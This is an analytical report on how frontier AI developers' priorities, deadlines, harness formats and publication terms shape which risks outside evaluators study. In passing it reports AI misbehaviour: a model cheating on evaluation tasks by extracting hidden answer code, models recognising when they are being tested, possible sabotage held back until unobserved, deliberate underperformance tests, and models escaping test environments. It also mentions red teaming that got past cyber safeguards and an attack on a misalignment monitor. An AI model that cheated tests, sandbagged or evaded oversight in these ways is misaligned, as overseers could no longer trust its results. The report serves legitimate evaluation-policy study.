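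Budish and colleagues used leukaemias and lymphomas to test whether early cancers get fewer trials simply because they are harder to treat. For these blood cancers, regulators accept surrogate endpoints, measures such as blood counts that stand in for survival, so a trial can finish without waiting for deaths. Among blood cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials. Blood cancers also had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate. Where patients die quickly and surrogate endpoints save little time, blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers, which counts against the idea that they are just easier to study. From this comparison, they estimate that cutting a year from the delay raises research by between 7% and 23%.

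A shortage of slow trials could still be reasonable, since society also benefits from getting treatments sooner, so the difference between funders is more informative. For each 10-point rise in survival, publicly funded trials fell by about 9% and privately funded ones by about 13%. Of the roughly 120 trials that ran for more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all had public money. Half the trials in the registry name no sponsor, which makes the overall split between public and private funding less reliable but probably doesn't affect the difference between the two rates of decline. That difference may exist because governments care more about the distant future than companies do, or because governments fund slow trials when companies won't.

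Budish and colleagues suggest two reasons for the companies' behaviour, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. One is that managers may be impatient. The other is that companies file patents before trials begin, so a long trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition.

Their work also suggests a remedy. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and cholesterol are critical risk factors for heart disease. Regulators later accepted both as surrogate endpoints, which let companies test heart drugs quickly. No single company had much reason to pay for the original study, because its rivals would also have benefited. An independent funder of AI research might do something similar by establishing whether a short test predicts how a model behaves over months of use. This validation is essential because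 the heart-rhythm drugs in Holman and Bruner's history killed people despite passing a quick test.

### The price of moving a scientist

Individual scientists change topics less easily than companies, which can reassign staff or hire new ones. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls from the US National Institutes of Health that offer money for research on a particular topic. The sample covered about 450 calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million. Myers measured how closely each call resembled a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied.

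Scientists mostly applied for funding in areas where they already worked. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity between their work and the funded topic had about 100 times the effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile, and the amount of money on offer mattered far less. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that persuading a scientist to make a fairly small change of direction takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract doesn't include this figure, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guide.

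This is evidence against the idea that evaluators simply switch topics when developers offer fees. A specialist in deception is unlikely to become a virologist to win a contract. If developers' money changes the field, it probably does so mainly by affecting which organisations grow and whom they hire, as in the selection models. The difficulty of switching is another reason to expect evaluators to stay in a domain after demand falls.

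Academic scientists have more freedom than evaluation firms' staff, though. Myers (2016), in *The Direction of Biomedical Science*, notes that scientists largely choose their own work, so anyone who wants to steer them has to use incentives. A vendor's contract specifies the subject, so an employee may end up working on it even if they would never have applied for a grant to study it. Myers's results therefore probably understate how far a buyer can shift what paid evaluators study.

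Funders can also influence how people work on a topic. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants of varying size and length and asked how each would affect their research. Longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed. Longer grants also made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. The answers describe intentions rather than behaviour, but they suggest that a long grant might slow an evaluator's pace without making its staff more willing to take risks, if their jobs depend on the next grant.

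### Whether the findings carry over to AI evaluation

The market for a type of drug consists of millions of patients, whose ages change slowly and predictably, while only a few developers buy frontier AI evaluations. If one of three similar customers loses interest in a threat domain, a third of the demand disappears at once, so each developer's priorities should have much more influence than those of any single buyer in medicine. Unpredictable demand partly offsets this influence. Evaluators can't forecast the decisions of three companies as well as drug makers can forecast the number of 60-year-olds, and an evaluator that fears a sudden change may invest in general skills, such as building harnesses, that suit several domains. On balance, having few buyers probably makes their influence on research topics stronger and its direction less predictable.

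Faster product cycles should strengthen the preference for quick work because a release date is a hard deadline. A result that arrives a week late cannot inform the decision to release the model, so a short delay can destroy most of its value to the developer. The reasons that apply to cancer drugs matter less here, since evaluators do not depend on patents in the same way and a delay of a few months matters little to an ordinary investor. If each extra year reduces research by 7% to 23%, a study that took three months longer would attract only about 2% to 6% less. Missing a release is less serious if the findings also apply to the next model. Some developers will also wait for slower work, as OpenAI's four-month arrangement with Apollo Research shows.

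Philanthropic money should weaken the developers' influence, but the cancer data suggest it will not remove that influence entirely. Public funders paid for about three quarters of the trials with a known sponsor, yet slow trials were still scarce, partly because public funders also tended to choose quick ones. Foundations that share the developers' views about which dangers matter will likewise do little to offset the developers' influence.

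The developer's control over the model is the difference most likely to make the effect larger than in medicine. When companies avoided slow cancer research, the government could pay for some of it directly, often by testing new uses of drugs already on the market. A foundation can't do the same when a developer refuses access to an unreleased model or its training, although it can fund research on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers' priorities should therefore have the most effect on questions about training and internal use that take a long time to answer, and the least on questions that a researcher can answer with a downloaded model.

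## Which risks developers ask outsiders to test

Developers have described some of their priorities in public invitations to outside researchers and in accounts of tests that outsiders have done. These documents show which threat domains a developer says it wants covered, and some also show what it later used. They include a lot about OpenAI, a fair amount about Anthropic and very little about Google DeepMind or Meta.

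### Anthropic's call of July 2024

The most detailed request is Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, from July 2024. Anthropic offered to fund outside organisations to build new evaluations because demand for good ones was outpacing supply. The call is old for this field and may not match what Anthropic wants now, but an evaluator planning its hiring in 2024 could use it to predict what a large customer would need.

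Anthropic's request listed tests of its AI Safety Levels first, then broader measures of capability and safety, then tools for building evaluations. The AI Safety Levels are the tiers in its safety framework that determine which safeguards a model needs, given what the model can do. All three areas appeared under the heading of highest priorities, so the order alone is weak evidence of a ranking.

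Anthropic's advice to applicants is better evidence. It listed ten qualities of a good evaluation. The first was that a test be hard enough to measure the capabilities in Levels 3 and 4 of the framework, or expert human performance. The last was that a safety test be realistic enough to convince experts that a high-scoring model could cause a major incident. That standard would have been hard to meet with a test for slow or diffuse harms, even though Anthropic invited some proposals for such tests.

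Six domains came under the Safety Levels:

- cyberattack, especially finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and moving through a network after breaking in
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including both help with making them and the design of more harmful ones
- autonomy, which covered AI research, self-replication and other independent action
- other national security risks, which applicants had to define for themselves
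- social manipulation, such as disinformation
- misalignment, where a model has goals its developers did not intend

Anthropic was much more specific about some of these risks than others. For AI research, it wanted to know whether a model performed like a junior, median or expert research engineer. For cyberattacks, it named the steps of an attack and suggested a type of exercise. On social manipulation, it mostly described open questions about how persuasive ability adds to real-world risk and how to separate a model's contribution from other influences on people. On misalignment, it described models that might deceive or sabotage an organisation, then proposed evaluations to "monitor such abilities". That wording is closer to a capability evaluation than to a propensity evaluation.

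An evaluator could have started designing a suite of cyberattack tests from the call alone, but a group interested in misalignment would first have had to decide what to measure. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, this difference should push evaluators towards cyberattack tests even if Anthropic cared equally about both risks, because a customer can more easily check work against a precise specification.

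The rest of the call was much broader, and some of it had little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic invited tests of bias, discrimination, over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment and economic effects. It asked for capability benchmarks in more languages, but not for tests of whether safeguards work equally well in each. It also hoped to fund tens of thousands of new questions and tasks in advanced science, which would show how useful a model is as well as how dangerous. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) presented the whole programme as a response to criticism of existing benchmarks.

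Much less is known about what Anthropic bought. The call includes neither a budget nor the names of any recipients, and no list of the projects it funded is readily available. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches grants for developing new AI benchmark* reports that the company was also interested in investing in or acquiring the most promising projects, which could have moved some outside expertise into Anthropic. The call is therefore evidence only of what Anthropic said it wanted. The money may have gone to all the subjects Anthropic invited, or mostly to the Safety Levels.

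### OpenAI's requests and the tests of GPT-5

OpenAI made a more open-ended offer in December 2024, when *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to use its next models before release. They could build evaluations of capabilities, behaviours or propensities. They could also prepare controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause significant harm, and OpenAI encouraged scenarios that widely used models could not yet carry out. Its examples of suitable work were a comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research, a set of scheming evaluations, and AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how harmful AI agents are.

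By November 2025 OpenAI had a shorter list of example areas where it uses independent evaluations: biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming. Its outside tests of GPT-5 match these areas well. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and an assessment of laboratory planning covered biology, and other evaluators tested cyberattack capabilities and scheming. The match is loosest for self-improvement. The nearest tests were METR's time-horizon measurement and other work on long-running autonomy, but a model that can complete long software tasks may still be poor at choosing which AI experiments to run.

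The four areas where OpenAI says it wants outside testing therefore seem to match the tests it arranged. But OpenAI published both lists in the same post, after the tests of GPT-5, so the four areas may just describe what it had already arranged. A stronger test would compare a list published in advance with the work that followed.

The post also shows that a network of physicians and an expert council on wellbeing advise OpenAI on mental health, a subject OpenAI doesn't list for independent testing. These advisers may well change how a model behaves, but they don't normally build test suites or train specialists to run them. If developers ask outsiders to test models on virology but only to advise on wellbeing, evaluation firms will have more reason to hire virologists than psychologists.

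Anthropic's call and OpenAI's list overlap on biology, cyberattack, AI research and deception. The main subjects found only in Anthropic's call are manipulation, societal effects and languages. But Anthropic was asking for tests that did not yet exist, which encourages a long list, while OpenAI was describing work that evaluators already knew how to do.

### Shared funds, new grants and shared access

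Developers also fund research jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners in late 2023. The fund has received more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, for new methods of evaluation, red teaming and benchmarking. Philanthropists provided some of the money, so the fund's choices are imperfect evidence of what developers want.

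Virology is the clearest example of funding that led to a finished test. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virus research, with photographs and micrographs. SecureBio made the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academics, and OpenAI included the test among its outside evaluations of GPT-5. The fund also supported about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons from Nemesys Insights. The Forum itself and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, paid for a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices complete a difficult biological procedure.

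Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a second round of 11 grants from December 2025, totaling more than $5 million and chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, four projects concern biology or laboratory science, three concern cyberattacks, two study systems of several AI agents, and none is about persuasion. The other two appear to be Apollo Research's work on detecting scheming and a comparison of models' safety with the strength of attacks on them.

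The fund had also asked for proposals on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and text, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. The fund may have asked for work on more subjects than it wanted to pay for, or the proposals on this one may just have been weaker. The remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum has standing workstreams on biology, cyberattack, nuclear risk, security and safety frameworks, but none devoted to deception or manipulation.

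The best evidence that developers will pay for other subjects is a newer programme. In August 2026, Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for independent evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing, along with access to its models and technical support. The grants total about as much as the Safety Fund's whole second round. Recipients must publish their tests as open-source projects, so other developers can use them for free. Anthropic describes wellbeing as particularly hard to evaluate because a person in distress may reveal it only gradually over a long conversation. Its decision to fund this work suggests that developers will pay to study more than what is easy to measure. The programme is too new for its results to be judged.

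Developers also show their priorities by giving outsiders access. When METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In September, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

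Google DeepMind and Meta have also allowed some outside study. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an assessment of whether AI models could act against their developers from inside the company. METR's researchers led the work in close collaboration with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, so it shows what the four companies were willing to allow, but perhaps not what any of them would have commissioned.

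The table below separates what developers have asked for from what they are known to have funded, used or allowed. A dash means that the documents discussed so far contain no example, though one may exist. This caveat matters most for Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Threat domain | Anthropic, stated | Anthropic, revealed | OpenAI, stated | OpenAI, revealed | Google DeepMind and Meta, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
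| Biological and chemical weapons | 2024 call | Safety Fund | 2025 list | Outside tests of GPT-5; Safety Fund | Safety Fund (Google only) |
| Cyberattack | 2024 call | Safety Fund | 2025 list | Outside tests of GPT-5; Safety Fund | Safety Fund (Google only) |
| Autonomy and AI research | 2024 call | METR's review of the 2026 risk report | 2024 offer, 2025 list | METR's test of GPT-5 | – |
| Scheming and loss of control | 2024 call | METR's four-company assessment | 2024 offer, 2025 list | Outside tests of GPT-5; METR's four-company assessment | METR's four-company assessment |
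| Persuasion | 2024 call | – | – | – | – |
| Wellbeing and societal effects | 2024 call, 2026 grants | $5 million promised | – | Advisory groups | – |
| Capability in many languages | 2024 call | – | – | – | – |

Only the domains linked to safety frameworks have several customers. An evaluator that built a virology or cyberattack suite could hope to sell it more than once, but only Anthropic has asked for tests of persuasion, wellbeing or language coverage. If a new suite needs several buyers to cover its costs, tests in those three subjects will depend on grants like Anthropic's.

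### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

The risks covered by a safety framework can change. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the dangers in the first version of its framework, published in December 2023. At the most serious level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, even one that went against their interests.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is set partly in terms of deaths. It planned to manage the risk instead through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The new version of the framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. It also introduced research categories, none of them for persuasion,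 to cover possible dangers that did not yet qualify for tracking, including long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported praise for the clearer categories and criticism of the decision on persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excuses OpenAI. An assessment generated by OpenAI's own o3 model described the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category. A model's output proves little, but the recommendation is sensible because a research category would have kept some work going without requiring a test before every release.

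If outside work follows safety frameworks, outside work on persuasion should have declined after OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. The available lists fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it. OpenAI's account of the outside tests of GPT-5 includes deception but not persuasion, and the Safety Fund's December 2025 grants don't mention persuasion either. But OpenAI's account of who tested o3, which came out at about the time of the change, didn't include persuasion, so outside evaluators may already have been doing little persuasion work for OpenAI. The lists also leave out whatever academics, governments and other developers were studying. A proper test would count studies of persuasion before and after the change, and check whether groups that work for OpenAI cut back more than others.

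The list of dangers that a developer must test for before release doesn't fully determine what it asks outsiders to study. Evaluators were working on scheming before OpenAI's framework included it. OpenAI cited outside scheming evaluations as a model for applicants in December 2024, four months before it added deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards to its research categories. Scheming was also among the outside tests of GPT-5, although it is not one of the framework's three tracked categories.

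Governments have since added other risks. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice, published three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, commits signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. The last of these brings persuasion back for any developer that signs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expressed support for the code, while Meta said it would not sign. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also lists propensities that signatories should consider as possible sources of risk, including discriminatory bias, disregard for the law and collusion with other AI models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including Google and Meta signed in September 2026, adds a commitment to stop models from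 hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this commitment to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI went beyond their test environments. The accord also covers alignment and cyber, biological and chemical risks, during both training and deployment, and calls for outside auditors to check the controls. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary.

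### Whether alarming results suit developers

Developers might favour certain domains because frightening results make their models look impressive. Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written after OpenAI released its o1 model, argues that evaluators face this kind of pressure from two directions.

Some of the pressure comes from journalists and social media users, who pay attention when a model can do something new and dangerous. Results about propensity are harder to communicate, because most people notice only whether a model could, can or will misbehave. A finding that a model deceives its users 1% of the time makes nearly as good a headline as a finding of 50%, so the extra work of measuring the rate properly gets little attention.

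Developers add to the pressure for striking results because evidence of a dangerous ability can also make a model look more capable. A model that can plan a cyberattack is probably good at programming, and Leicht thinks that evidence of scheming and planning supports OpenAI's claim to be on the way to human-level AI. A developer can promote such findings by deciding which evaluators get access and what to feature in its system cards. Leicht worries that evaluators may therefore favor striking capability results over propensity research and narrower studies of how particular harms happen.

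Leicht suggests separating the people who run evaluations from those who decide which ones are needed. Evaluators would become more ordinary businesses, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and direct their work. Evaluators would still depend on customers, but different customers would decide what they test.

The essay describes incentives but documents no case in which a developer chose a domain for publicity, though some of OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument. Its December 2024 offer specifically invited demonstrations of serious harm that widely used models could not yet cause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model, and in the same passage reported significant advances in coding.

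But results like these also trigger safeguards that can delay a model's release or make it less useful to customers. Persuasion also fits Leicht's argument poorly. A model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything would be at least as impressive as one that could break into a computer network, yet OpenAI stopped tracking the danger of persuasion. And Anthropic will gain little prestige from paying outsiders to test whether its models harm people's mental health.

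One could reply to Leicht that developers chose these domains because experts consider their risks the most severe. Engineered pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure could kill a great many people. The EU code and the White House accord both include biological and cyber risks, but their agreement is only modest support because developers signed the accord themselves and the code's drafters took existing international approaches into account. A ranking made before the first safety frameworks appeared, by experts with no ties to developers, would be much stronger evidence.

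OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger also cover more than severity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A severe danger that nobody can measure yet therefore does not qualify. It can become a research category, where OpenAI says it is investing in better threat models and tests, but the company decides which dangers to include.

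## How required formats, deadlines and publication terms favour some methods

An evaluator studying deception might put 10,000 automated questions to a model or follow a few hundred of its users for a year. Developers influence this choice through the format they ask for, the time they allow, and the terms on which evaluators may publish or reuse their work.

### Automated tests and large numbers of tasks

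When Anthropic invited new evaluations in 2024, it wanted tests that it could run on existing infrastructure "with minimal setup" and automate where possible. All else being equal, it preferred 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to 100, though it also said that small, high-quality sets were valuable. It offered to fund tools that would let subject experts write tests and export them in the right format without knowing how to program.

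These preferences suit a company that tests many versions of a model, because repeating a test many times is only practical if nobody has to supervise it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots from training and reported the highest score.

More tasks also make a score more precise. If a model succeeds at a proportion p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

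1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 10 percentage points with 100 tasks, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. A developer comparing two similar versions of a model needs a margin as small as 1 point. But extra tasks don't help if the test measures the wrong thing, and Anthropic admitted that this was common. When models scored highly on earlier safety tests, experts usually decided that the results weren't enough to worry them.

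Large automated test suites can detect some rare behaviour. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. After 10,000, it is 0.03%, or 300 incidents. This calculation only works if the test runs resemble real use. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research when it tested Opus 4.6, but warned that a model might wait until it was confident nobody would catch it. Running the same scenario more often can't rule that out. The institute also found that Opus 4.6 identified which of two conversations was an evaluation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor.

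Slow effects on people are even harder to fit into this format. A person may take months to become dependent on a model, but an automated task ends when the model finishes it. Simulated users can replace real ones only if researchers already know how real users react.

Besides tests of dependence and attachment, Anthropic wanted controlled trials that compare people working with and without a model, and hoped eventually to run them regularly with thousands of participants. A trial can need that many people to detect a modest difference. If, in a hypothetical case, 20% of people complete a task unaided and 25% complete it with a model's help, a trial needs about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic offered to support networks of motivated participants and software for running trials, because the lack of both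 was holding such trials back. An applicant with a question set could therefore meet the criteria with existing tools, but one who wanted to run a large trial first had to help build the networks and software.

Anthropic's preferences may have changed since 2024, because automated tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyberattack evaluations. Its benchmark scores had also roughly reached the level below which the company could easily rule out dangerous autonomy. For its decision on autonomy, Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and it said that it might need to use more expert judgement in future.

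Harder automated tests can be very expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cyberattack benchmark. He says the company would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities to build it responsibly, and these can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

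### OpenAI's common harness

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through its Codex harness as a "common floor", but they can add harnesses of their own.

OpenAI has good evidence that the harness matters. GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyberattack exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context during a long run. In a similar exercise, performance improved by up to 59% when the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), and it was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator with a small token budget could easily conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

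The playbook covers three kinds of claim: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. For each, OpenAI recommends a type of harness and lists the evidence to report. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment or propensities. It says this needs more work, partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves. Like Anthropic's 2024 call, the playbook gives less guidance to evaluators who study propensities than to those who measure capabilities.

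The two kinds of test are hard to separate in practice. When METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, but considered neither figure a robust measurement. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A shared harness would make cheating rates easier to compare, but the rates might not hold in a different harness.

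METR said it concentrated on capabilities because capability currently limits the risk of catastrophic loss of control more than alignment does, so OpenAI's format doesn't explain the choice. METR had also left alignment out of its GPT-5 assessment, nine months before the playbook appeared. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid having its abilities removed or its release blocked. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples Apollo saw moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. OpenAI makes reasoning traces available for this kind of work. Evaluators with the right access can therefore study propensities without an agreed format.

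### How long evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. The main entries since late 2024 are:

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
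| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
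| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures show short testing periods but no steady decline, since METR had much longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview. They also cover only the cases where somebody disclosed the testing time. Testers, however, describe a decline. TechBriefly (2025) reported that OpenAI staff and outside testers had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities had emerged only after two months. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks.

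The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Of the cases in the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close, with access four weeks before release. The US government may get a similar amount of time. R&D World reports that a US order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners.

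*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the time available limits the methods evaluators can use. With three weeks or less, they can find obvious problems using public benchmarks, basic prompting and standard red teaming, but they usually can't design a new method, adapt an old one or repeat a failed test. With 20 business days or more, they can develop tests for the particular model, fix faults and collect more data.

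The outside tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show how a deadline can favour existing methods. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days and a set of sabotage scenarios, and it produced a result. Apollo Research received one version of the model 12 days before release and a second version two days later. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken too long to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card therefore contains a finding from the institute, which could already test for sabotage, but none from Apollo, which needed a new method.

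Evaluators may also have no chance to retest after a developer fixes a problem. In April 2026, the UK institute found a way around GPT-5.5's cyberattack safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version.

The next table gives rough estimates of what evaluators could do in a week, a month or a year of access. The estimates are for a small team that has prepared as much as it can beforehand.

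| Design | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Run an existing set | Write and check a small new set | Build a large set and compare the model with experts |
| Agent task suite | Run an existing suite on a limited budget | Adapt the suite, improve the harness and repeat failed runs | Build a new suite |
| Controlled trial with people | Brief tasks with volunteers already waiting | A modest trial of tasks that take hours or days | A large trial, or one in which people learn a difficult skill |
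| Longitudinal study | Not possible | A pilot | Several rounds of measurement with the same people |

Short deadlines favour methods that evaluators can prepare in advance, and they make it hard to follow up anything unexpected. Preparation helps most with question sets and task suites. An evaluator might spend a year building a suite and then run it in a week, so a short deadline doesn't prevent the work as long as the evaluator knows what to build. Preparation helps much less with a longitudinal study, because most of the time is spent waiting for people to change. Trials fall in between, because a ready network of participants, like the ones Anthropic offered to support in 2024, would save months of recruitment but wouldn't shorten the tasks.

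Slow studies also risk finishing after the developer has released a newer model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. A three-month trial of Opus 4.5 that began on its release date would have ended after Opus 4.6 came out. Its results could still have been useful for questions about people's habits that don't depend on the exact version.

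Even a finished task suite may not fit into a short testing period. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 50 cyberattack tasks ten times each, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. To get through those 50 billion tokens in five days, the model would have to process about 116,000 tokens per second. Axios reports that evaluators often share a single access point that limits how much each can use. They may have to reduce the token budget, the number of attempts or the number of tasks, and would then learn less about either the model's best performance or its rare failures.

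Some requests have no release deadline. METR's *Updates* records a three-week exercise in October 2026, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November. Such studies examine how a developer monitors its models and argues for their safety. An evaluator can't learn much about either from a week with a new model. Researchers can also start a slow study of the public version after release. Deadlines therefore most affect new studies of unreleased models.

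### What evaluators may publish and reuse

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. One excerpt allows the evaluator to use "Supplier Work Product", presumably whatever it creates or discovers under the contract, for non-commercial research, academic publication, science and education. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written permission to disclose confidential information and its prior written approval for any publication. Another excerpt makes the work product itself confidential and bars the evaluator from using confidential information "commercially or otherwise" except to do work for OpenAI.

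These terms could make it hard for a vendor to sell the same test twice. If a vendor writes 200 new cyberattack tasks for OpenAI and they count as work product, it might be able to describe them in a paper, but it couldn't sell them to Anthropic. Like the evaluator with a single customer in the earlier test-suite example, it would have to charge OpenAI far more to break even.

A vendor should be able to keep the right to sell its test suite if it finishes the suite before signing, because the confidentiality clause exempts information that the vendor can show it already had. This gives vendors a reason to bring a standard product rather than design new tests in response to what they find in the model. How far vendors do this is unknown. OpenAI calls the contract excerpts illustrative, they come from more than one agreement, and the full contracts may define work product more narrowly.

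The rules on unreleased models make some subjects harder to publish on than others. OpenAI treats a model's outputs as confidential if that version is not public when the evaluator wants to publish. An evaluator who tested the version that OpenAI releases can therefore hope to publish soon after the release. A researcher who compares snapshots from different stages of training, for instance to see when deception first appears, relies on versions that may never be released. Under the terms in one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. Two years is a long wait in this field, and a company might class details of training as trade secrets.

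METR takes no fees from developers, but its posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol still needed OpenAI's approval. METR says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, but that METR was free to publish anything based only on public information. It also says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone.

OpenAI seems to have used this power lightly with METR. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect the conclusions.

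Even light redactions could influence what evaluators choose to study. A capability test usually produces a score, which readers can use without seeing every answer. But claims about deception often depend on what the model wrote as it reasoned, so other researchers need long extracts to check the evaluator's interpretation. An evaluator who expects those extracts to be redacted has slightly less reason to study deception. The effect is probably small, since OpenAI has approved publications on such subjects, including Apollo Research's report on o1.

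### The developers' reasons

Security is a serious concern, especially when evaluators test models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyberattack tests run by outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in one case, but Irregular had intended to isolate its test. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. Charnock and colleagues say that an evaluator with detailed access might work out parts of a model's design, and that one who works for several developers might carry knowledge between them.

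These risks justify keeping attack methods and details of unreleased models secret, but they don't justify stopping a vendor from selling a test suite that contains neither. OpenAI gives reasons for its rules on confidentiality and review, but none for requiring research use to be non-commercial. A customer that pays for a new test may reasonably want some control over it. It could pay more for exclusive rights or let the vendor resell the test after a fixed period. Either arrangement would give the vendor less reason to avoid new designs.

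OpenAI also reviews publications for factual accuracy. Outsiders can easily misunderstand a system they have had for a week, so a developer's comments should improve their reports. But a right to comment would be enough to correct mistakes. Developers need the power to refuse publication only to protect secrets, and contracts could limit it to that.

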